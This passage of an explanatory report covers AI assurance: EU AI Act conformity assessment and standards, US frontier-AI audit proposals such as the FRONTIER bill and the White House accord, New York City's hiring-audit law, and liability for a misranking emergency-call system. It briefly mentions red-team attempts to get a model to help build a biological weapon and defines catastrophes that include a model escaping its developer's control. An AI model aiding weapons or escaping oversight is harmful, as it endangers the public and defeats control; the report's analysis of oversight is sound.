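The emergency-call software therefore qualifies for internal control, unless its maker also presents it as a medical device, for example by claiming that it diagnoses cardiac arrest. The maker would then have to follow the medical device procedure, which requires a notified body for most software that guides diagnosis or treatment.

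Internal control is first-party assessment, so the Act relies on the threat of later checks to keep providers honest. Authorities can demand the documentation and inspect the data and, in some cases, the source code. Those checks may come only after someone has been hurt. Authorities can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to the other uses in Annex III without new legislation, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

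### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are broad, and a company needs more detail to know, for example, what counts as adequate testing. Harmonised standards are meant to provide that detail. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, who include researchers at the Commission, write that this presumption applies only if the reference has been published in the Official Journal.

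Because of the presumption, if the emergency-call company had followed a harmonised standard, an authority would have to show why that was not enough. Otherwise, the company would have to persuade the authority that its own method satisfied the Act. For biometric systems, harmonised standards can also determine whether the provider may use internal control or must use a notified body.

The presumption of conformity helps only a company that actually followed these standards, and only for the requirements they cover. It is therefore narrower than the European Commission's description of manufacturers who rely on them as "automatically deemed compliant" suggests. The presumption doesn't prove that the product is safe, and an authority can order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. It also doesn't decide a claim for compensation under the Product Liability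 Directive.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited that standard under the Act. The standard also covers only an organisation's management system, whereas the Act sets requirements for each high-risk system to protect the people it affects. Researchers at the Commission have found important mismatches between international standards and the Act. When the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked about this, the European Commission (2025) replied that the European standards were supposed to cover all the Act's requirements. A company that already holds the certificate can reuse much of the work but must still show that its product complies.

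The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and they are late. The first, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published by CEN-CENELEC, the two organisations that wrote the standard, describes it as a standard for quality management systems and part of a broader suite. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

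EN 18286 covers the company's procedures, so it cannot be used to show that the software itself meets the requirements on accuracy, data, logging or human oversight. It also doesn't exempt a maker of emotion-recognition software from using a notified body, because that exemption depends on standards for the system's own requirements. Such a company has to use a notified body until the Commission cites those standards or adopts its own "common specifications" in their place.

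### A self-certification that fell short

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (January 2026) describe taking an emotion-recognition system through a full cycle of self-assessment. The system came from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads viewers' faces and the film changes with their expressions. The researchers used a question catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

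Because the installation's original software was no longer in development, the researchers rebuilt its model so that they could fix any faults. In their first assessment, they found that the data contained too little information about age and race to check whether the model treated groups fairly. They adapted the data, improved the model and its documentation, and assessed the model again. The new version was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. Testing also exposed reliability problems that a review of the documents could have missed.

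But the researchers assessed only those two dimensions. For lack of time, they left out others that they had also rated as medium risk. The result therefore provides little evidence on human oversight or cybersecurity, both of which the Act covers. Fraunhofer had also finished the catalogue before the EU settled the Act's final text. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so passing it creates no presumption of conformity.

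Even a perfect result in all six dimensions would not have met the Act's assessment requirements. Article 43 would have required assessment by a notified body, because emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses and no harmonised standards for its technical requirements were available. The researchers broke no law, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply in January 2026. If a company uses the same method after those duties begin and the standards are still unavailable, it will be selling a product without the required assessment.

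Autischer and colleagues conclude that the catalogue is useful preparation. Their experience supports this, since the assessment led them to fix real faults. But they assessed a model they had rebuilt to pass, so their favourable result is weak evidence of what an independent assessor would have found.

### The 2026 delay and other amendments

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The main reasons it gives are that the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. Companies would have had to comply without knowing in detail what compliance meant, and some would have needed assessors who were not yet available.

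The Act gives older systems more time. If the emergency-call company lawfully sells its first copy in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same system without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen would not count as a significant change, but replacing the ranking model probably would. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A public dispatch service could therefore lawfully be using software in 2029 that nobody has assessed under the Act.

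Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 also includes measures to increase the supply of assessors. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, if their existing notification shows that they meet certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where the law covering the product provides for it, a notified body can submit a single application for designation under both that law and the AI Act.

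A new list of codes shows which kinds of AI each body is competent to assess. This partly addresses the competence problem, because a firm that understands medical scanners may know little about language models. A body assessing the RIOT system, for example, would need the code for emotion recognition and probably the one for image and video processing. Agents share a code with other "emerging" technologies.

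For regulated products, the assessment must now include the quality management system that the AI Act requires. But a manufacturer does not have to use a notified body just because its product contains high-risk AI. If the law governing the product lets manufacturers avoid one by following harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements. Few manufacturers could do this today because those standards are missing. Machinery is no longer part of this system, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

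A provider that needs a notified body can normally choose any of them, which creates a conflict of interest because the company picks its own auditor. But when the same company makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, the Commission's AI Office is now responsible for any third-party assessment. This might apply to a frontier developer that adds emotion recognition to its own chatbot. The Commission delegates the assessment to a notified body, which can lose the job if it performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the body has less to gain from being lenient if the Commission decides who gets the work.

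### Who decides what is safe enough

Critics of harmonised standards object that they let private committees make political decisions. Suppose a standard for emergency-call software set a maximum rate of misranked critical calls. The committee would be deciding how much risk callers must accept in return for faster dispatch. If the standard instead required companies only to choose a maximum by a documented procedure, each company would make that decision, and the presumption of conformity would help protect its choice.

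The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has acknowledged that the standards bodies must make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained that the Commission had not made the process open or balanced. According to the Ombudsman's account of the complaint, the Commission had not required the standards bodies to publish the names of the committee's members or the interests they represented. Minutes were not public either, and the organisation argued that big technology companies dominated the work.

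The main reply is that elected lawmakers set the goals and the Commission remains in control. It writes the request, reviews each standard and can refuse to cite it, or cite it with restrictions. Its officials also take part in the committee's work. Consumers have some representation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The standards are voluntary, so companies may comply in other ways. Legislators would also struggle to write detailed test methods themselves, or to keep them up to date.

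This reply is strongest on the Commission's power to reject a bad standard. It is weaker on companies' freedom to ignore the standards, since a biometrics company that does so must pay a notified body to assess its system. It also doesn't address the complaint about secrecy, because citizens can't judge how well the Commission supervised the committee if they can't see who argued for what.

The inquiry's outcome supports parts of both positions. On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps. Two days later, the Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that it had asked the Commission for more openness.

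### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the language model that the emergency-call company might build on, does not go through conformity assessment or receive a CE marking. Since August 2025, its provider has instead had to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. If the emergency-call company uses the model in a high-risk system, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the model's provider will supply.

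Providers of the most capable models have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

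Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 confirms that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but that doing so creates no presumption of conformity. Signatories therefore have less legal protection than a harmonised standard would give them.

The Code requires qualified, independent outside evaluators to assess a model for systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests. A provider can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The provider sends the AI Office its own report on the model, along with the evaluators'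 available reports or an explanation of why there was no outside evaluation.

These rules go further than internal control, but they leave the choice of evaluator to the provider. The exceptions could also matter a great deal in a field with few qualified evaluators. If a developer argues that its new model is as safe as the last one, an outsider might want to test that claim.

The Code also calls for some internal assurance by companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. An internal audit team could take the assurance role, but it would still be a first-party assessor.

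The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. That date did not change when the high-risk rules were delayed, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

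## Audit requirements in the United States

No US federal law requires frontier AI developers to undergo outside audits. As of December 2026, there is one state law that will require such audits from 2028, a federal bill, a company's draft of another federal bill, and a voluntary agreement between six companies and the White House. They differ most in what the auditor has to decide, which can be whether a company follows its own safety plan (an audit of compliance) or whether the plan is good enough (an assessment of adequacy).

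### A weak plan, faithfully followed

A frontier developer's safety plan can have the same flaw as the emergency-call company's twenty-call check. Suppose the plan requires testers to make 100 attempts before each release to get the model to help with a biological weapon, and says the company will release the model if every attempt fails. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past the safeguards, the test has less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing the weakness. An auditor who finds 100 failed attempts in the log will still report full compliance.

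Suppose another developer promises 10,000 test attempts and makes only 9,000. Its testers would almost certainly have found the same weakness, but the auditor has to report that the company broke its plan. If auditors check only whether companies follow their plans, companies have a reason to promise less testing.

Compliance audits are still useful. Outsiders can criticise a company's published plan, but only someone with access to the company's records can tell whether it follows the plan. Compliance is also much easier to judge than adequacy, because the auditor only has to compare the records with the plan.

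### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, which the laws call a framework, and to report serious incidents. Only Illinois requires an outside audit.

| State | Law | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026 | Not required |
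| New York | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), in force from January 2027 | Every year, with the duty starting in January 2028 |

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed an AI safety law that applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

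The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. But a process that works as intended can still be too weak. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits will check compliance with the companies' own standards, so the developer that promised 100 attempts could pass. It also reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, which disappeared from the RAISE Act after months of negotiation and heavy influence from industry.

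### The FRONTIER bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require outsiders to examine both compliance and adequacy. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. The draft they released in June would have had licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) examine both twice a year (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The July bill sets different rules for each examination.

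It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The audit duties apply only to developers that reach thresholds for both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
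| AI development spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| What outsiders examine | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Compliance, and also the adequacy of the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards |
| Who examines it | A competent third party, with no licence | The same for compliance; a licensed IVO for adequacy |
| How often | Every year | Every year for compliance; at least every six months for adequacy |
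| When the duty starts | One year after the bill becomes law | The same for compliance; for adequacy, one year after the government first licenses an IVO that can take on clients |

A developer that crosses a threshold later would have 90 days to hire the assessor.

The compliance auditor would get access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer could require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the premises and forbid it to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. An IVO would have similar access, but the developer could impose only "narrowly tailored" restrictions, and the IVO's report would have to describe any important ones. The IVO would also examine the risks from models the developer uses only internally.

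The IVO would send its report to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time, which leaves the developer less opportunity to soften the findings. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that is enough. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report it within seven days, which would address the problem of conclusions going out of date between audits. If the IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for defying the order.

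The bill would penalize a developer for failing to follow its framework, but not for a finding of inadequacy. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A very large developer would face the same penalty if it didn't hire an IVO, refused access or failed to respond to a report. After a finding of inadequacy, the developer would have to say how it intends to respond, and the IVO could call the response inadequate, but the bill itself doesn't require the developer to do more unless the danger is imminent. Commerce could close part of this gap, because the bill directs it to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Commerce must also write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the wording leaves it unclear whether these would bind developers or only IVOs.

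### Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

An IVO would have to decide whether a developer's safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The bill gives no formula, but the natural one is

*B* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is the expected benefit over some period, *p* is the probability of a catastrophe in that period, and *L* is the loss it would cause. With several possible catastrophes, the assessor would add up their expected losses.

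The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If a model misranked emergency calls and more than 50 people died over a year as a result, the deaths would not qualify, because each would be a separate incident.

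Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion a year, and the only possible catastrophe is an attack that would cost $1 trillion. The model passes the test if the chance of an attack is below 5 per cent a year. If the benefits were $200 billion a year, it would pass at anything below 20 per cent. The test lets a more useful model be more dangerous. It also doesn't require every safeguard that is worth its cost. If the first model carried a 4 per cent risk, the expected loss would be $40 billion a year. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would cut that loss by $20 billion, but the developer could leave it out because the benefits exceed the expected loss without it.

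Nobody can directly measure whether the annual risk of a catastrophe is below 5 per cent. Establishing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 59 years of use without a catastrophe, even if neither the model nor its users changed. This uses the same calculation as for test runs without failures. Ten years without a catastrophe would show, with the same confidence, only that the risk is below about 26 per cent.

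The assessor could instead divide the risk into three parts: how many people will seriously attempt an attack with the model's help, how often they will get past the safeguards, and how often they will then succeed. Red teaming provides evidence about the safeguards, and experiments comparing people working with and without the model provide some evidence about how often attacks would succeed. Neither measures how many people will try. If reasonable estimates range from one attempt every ten years to ten a year, the expected loss varies a hundredfold, and the assessor's conclusion may depend more on which estimate is used than on any test.

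Benefits are also hard to estimate, because the developer holds much of the evidence about how people use a model and has an interest in a high estimate. Benefits and risks also fall on different people, yet the same calculation counts both the hour a day that a customer saves and the death of a bystander in an attack.

An assessor can more reliably answer narrower questions, such as how far the safeguards reduce successful misuse, how quickly the company would notice a theft of the model's weights, and whether other developers take precautions that this one doesn't. These answers would help an IVO identify an inadequate plan, but they wouldn't establish that a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

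Under the bill, each IVO applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and Commerce would decide whether they are adequate. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees this flexibility as a strength, because detailed technical standards written into law would soon be out of date. That is a good reason not to fix the tests in a statute, but the bill's approach leaves private bodies and the office that licenses them to decide how much risk the public should bear. Critics of the EU's harmonised standards raise the same objection. The developer would also choose its own IVO, so it could look for one whose method produces optimistic estimates.

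Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would discourage IVOs from being lenient, provided someone discovered the failures.

### Should evaluators need a licence?

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would also have independent evaluators assess frontier developers for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators would only have to register with Commerce. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, and that Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a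 safety backlash*, reports that developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court to block a model, whereas the FRONTIER bill would let the Secretary issue the order.

The main argument for licensing auditors is that unlicensed ones will compete to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, expects them to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. A ban on payment by results would not prevent this, because the developer would still choose its auditor. Under licensing, an auditor risks losing its licence, and the government can reject an unsound method before anyone relies on it. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, argues that licensed verifiers can still compete with one another.

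One argument against licensing is that it could delay assessments. Under the FRONTIER bill, Commerce would have 180 days to write licensing rules and would then have to review applications. Very large developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire an IVO, so adequacy assessments might not begin until more than 18 months after the bill became law. Registration could be much faster. The bill would also require IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, which could further shrink the small pool of qualified assessors.

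Licensing also depends on the competence and fairness of the licensor. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the bill does little to establish the office that would run the scheme. Pollution auditors in Gujarat could lose their licences for false reports, but many still falsified readings because the regulator seldom checked their work. A government hostile to one developer might also pressure that developer's IVO by threatening its licence. Hashim attributes the shape of Anthropic's draft to the company having been targeted by what he calls a capricious executive branch.

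These are reasons to design a licensing scheme carefully, but they don't justify forbidding the government to set any standards. A later auditor can check a compliance audit against the records, but an assessment of adequacy depends heavily on the method, so someone needs to decide which methods are good enough. The FRONTIER bill makes this distinction by requiring a licence only for adequacy assessments. A law could also start with registration and let the Commerce Department add standards later, which would avoid much of the delay.

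Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft by saying that it put the company's earlier policy proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Those proposals, which Quartz (2026) reported in June, called for at least one "qualified" independent evaluator, but the draft would let evaluators vouch for their own qualifications. Cimino said the company would rewrite the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough".

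### State audit laws and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, incident reporting, or outside audits of catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, apply civil rights law to companies that use AI, and set rules for the systems their own agencies buy.

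Hashim expects the bill to override the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. The word "enforce" supports this reading, but "new" suggests that older obligations might survive, and a court would probably have to decide. If Hashim is right and Congress passes the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits may never begin. The June draft would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill gives no end date. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal proposal so far on frontier safety but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

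If a federal compliance audit replaced the Illinois audit, little would be lost, because the FRONTIER bill's spending and revenue thresholds would cover the leading developers. States would lose more by being unable to require stronger audits later, particularly if Commerce licensed IVOs poorly.

The bill has made little progress. In September, the legislative tracker LegiScan listed it in *US HB9925* as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that one of its supporters wanted the committee to take it up in September. On 16 September the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, declined to commit to a date for a vote and said it might not happen until 2027, according to Mark (2026) in *No AI regulation until next year*. Three senators were also negotiating a separate AI safety bill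 that month, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The White House accord

For now, the only national commitment to outside audits is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the White House published the dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

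| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies have agreed when to hire auditors but not when the auditors must finish. The published dates also leave open what the auditors will examine, how much access they will have, who will see their reports, and what happens if they find a serious fault. A company could meet the December deadline by contracting for either a few weeks of testing or a much deeper investigation, which would provide very different levels of assurance.

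The dates allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Because the standards are internal, an audit would show whether the company complied with them but not whether they are adequate, unless the contract also requires the auditor to assess the standards themselves. Even so, the accord could produce audits a year before the Illinois law does.

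### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to score or rank job applicants or candidates for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias within the year before they use it. They must then publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the software. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

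The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. The law requires employers to publish this ratio but does not set a minimum acceptable value.

Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other factors. An employer that believes its recruiters give a score no more weight than an interview can conclude that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to explain that conclusion to anyone. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires a provider that claims an exemption for a listed high-risk use to at least document its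 reasons.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 13 notices to applicants and 18 published audits, which means about 5 per cent of the employers had published one. The rest may not have used hiring software, may have decided that theirs wasn't covered, or may have ignored the law. An outsider can't tell which, and the researchers called this "null compliance". The published audits are also a poor sample of hiring tools, because an employer with an embarrassing result has more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

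In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 per cent of the complaints never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

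This suggests that few audits were published partly because enforcement failed, although the 17 cases were only potential violations. Complaints were likely to be rare, since applicants often learn that software scored them only if the employer tells them. An employer that wrongly decides it isn't covered therefore also withholds the information that might prompt a complaint.

The FRONTIER bill would leave developers less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Its thresholds are amounts of computing power and money, which an outsider with access to the accounts can check. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department before developing or operating a frontier model, or face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The department would publish the list of registered developers, so anyone could compare it with the published audits and see which audits were missing.

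## Assurance evidence in court

Suppose a woman calls the dispatch service to say that her husband felt "an elephant on his chest" and has now gone quiet. He is in cardiac arrest, but the software ranks the call as non-urgent. The ambulance takes 14 minutes instead of six, and he dies. His family sues the company that made the software.

*Using Accountability Inputs* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists liability, regulators and the market as three structures that can use evaluations to hold AI companies accountable. A company's test reports, release approvals and audits are mostly written to get its product approved and sold, but in court both sides will search them for evidence.

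### What the family has to prove

The family's two main options are to sue in negligence or in product liability. In negligence, it must show that the company owed the caller's husband a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused his death, and what the family lost. In product liability, it must show a defect in the product instead of a breach of duty, so it can win even if the company was careful. The details differ between countries, and this account of negligence follows English and American law.

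| Element | What the family must show | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty (negligence only) | The company should have foreseen that careless work could hurt callers and patients | The risk assessment; the statement of intended use; the contract with the dispatch service |
| Breach (negligence) | The company took less than reasonable care | Test plans and results; release approvals; audit findings; the list of known faults and what the company did about each |
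| Defect (product liability) | The software was less safe than people were entitled to expect | Test results for similar calls; the stated error rate; instructions for use; incidents elsewhere |
| Causation | The low ranking led to the death | Logs of the software version, the ranking, the dispatcher's decision and the ambulances available |
| Damage | The death and the losses that followed | Medical and financial records; assurance records add almost nothing |

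Duty should be easy to prove, because the company probably acknowledged in its own risk assessment that a wrong ranking could kill someone. Causation may be much harder to prove, even with a perfect log. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients like this one survive if an ambulance comes in six minutes, and 10 survive if it takes 14. Of the 90 who die after the longer wait, 70 would have died anyway, so the delay causes only 20 of the deaths, or 22 per cent. A court that requires the family to show that the delay "more likely than not" caused the death would reject the claim, however careless the company had been. Some American courts compensate patients for the lost chance of survival instead. The House of Lords refused to do so in an English medical case, *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

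### Reasonable care and the cost of precautions

A company takes reasonable care if it does what a sensible company would have done in its position, given what it knew or should have known at the time. Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. For a single precaution, leaving it out is negligent if

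*C* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

where *C* is the cost of the precaution, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities of an accident without and with it, and *L* is the loss the accident would cause.

Suppose the software misranks 20 critical calls a year because callers use figures of speech, and one in ten of those mistakes leads to a death that a faster ambulance would have prevented. If a court values each of these two deaths at €3 million, the expected loss is €6 million a year. Collecting recordings of such calls and retraining the software would cost €400,000 a year and prevent half the deaths, saving €3 million. Under the formula, the company is negligent if it doesn't do this. Paying nurses to listen again to every call below the top band might prevent the remaining death, but if it cost €10 million, the company could reasonably decline.

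The result depends on the error rate. If figures of speech caused fewer than about three misranked calls a year, the retraining would cost more than it saved. The company's test records therefore matter as evidence of both the rate and what the company could have known about it before the death. A test with no calls containing figures of speech would not help either side prove the rate, but the family could argue that the company should have included such calls.

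This test considers each precaution separately, whereas the FRONTIER bill compares total benefits with total risks. The family can point to one cheap precaution that the company left out, and the company cannot defend that omission by citing the software's benefits to other callers.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and many of the numbers are guesses. The formula is more useful for identifying what the two sides dispute, which is usually whether a precaution was available, what it cost and how much difference it would have made.

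### Industry practice and safety laws

The company will probably say that it tested its software as thoroughly as its competitors did. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions, shows why this helps but isn't a complete defence. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had forecast bad weather, and other tugs had taken shelter, but the captains of these two had no working receivers. Hand found that only one tug line supplied receivers to its crews, so there was no general practice of carrying them. He held the tug owners liable anyway, because a receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

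Common practice is still good evidence of care, because an entire industry seldom ignores a cheap and obvious precaution. A company that does less than its competitors will have that practice used against it. But if every maker of emergency-call software had an engineer listen to twenty calls before each release, a court could still find them all careless. Running the software silently on live calls for three weeks seems comparable to the tug's radio, because it is cheap, uses available technology, and could have revealed the danger. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same standing as other evidence of good practice, but a court can decide that good practice required more.

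In most common-law courts, compliance with a safety statute is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it, because legislators usually set a minimum. A legislature can give compliance more weight, for example by creating a safe harbour. In the United States, federal approval can also block claims under state law. The Supreme Court decided in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that patients could not use state law to demand more of a medical device than federal regulators had required when they approved it.

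Breaking a safety law hurts a defendant more than obeying one helps. In many American states, an unexcused breach is negligence in itself, though the family must still prove causation, while in other states it is only evidence of negligence. Either way, the law must have been meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner broke a rule that required pens for animals on deck, and the sea washed a customer's sheep overboard. The customer lost his claim under the rule because Parliament had required the pens to stop disease from spreading. Similarly, the emergency-call company's failure to register its software in a public database would do little to help the family's case, but a breach of a duty to test on suitable data could help it a great deal.

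### Defects under the new EU directive

Since the dispatch service is in an EU country, the family may also be able to use *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, whether or not they were careless. The new rules cover only products that first reach the EU market, or first come into use there, on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products placed on the market that day under neither the new rules nor the old ones, and the EU corrected it in May. For software that changes every few weeks, the date of a release could determine which rules apply. A minor update to a product from 2025 probably doesn't count as a new product, but a new ranking model might.

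Under the Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts towards finding a defect, and this provision seems to fit this case closely.

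The company would reply that no software is perfect. It had told the dispatch service that the software might misrank up to one critical call in a thousand, and this was one of them. If human dispatchers make more mistakes, people may be safer with the software. The family could answer that the patient never saw the error rate, and that nobody expects emergency software to miss a common description of a heart attack. The Directive doesn't settle this argument. An average error rate should carry less weight if the records show that the software repeatedly fails on one recognisable kind of call, because the company could have fixed that.

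The company's responsibility also continues after the sale. Under the Directive, a manufacturer that can still update its software retains control over it, and can't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Records made after the first release therefore matter as much as earlier ones.

### Disclosure and presumptions

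The family has a recording of the call but none of the company's test results. Under the Directive, the family must first present enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and can take steps to keep them confidential, but secrecy alone is not a reason to refuse disclosure. The company can also ask for evidence from the family.

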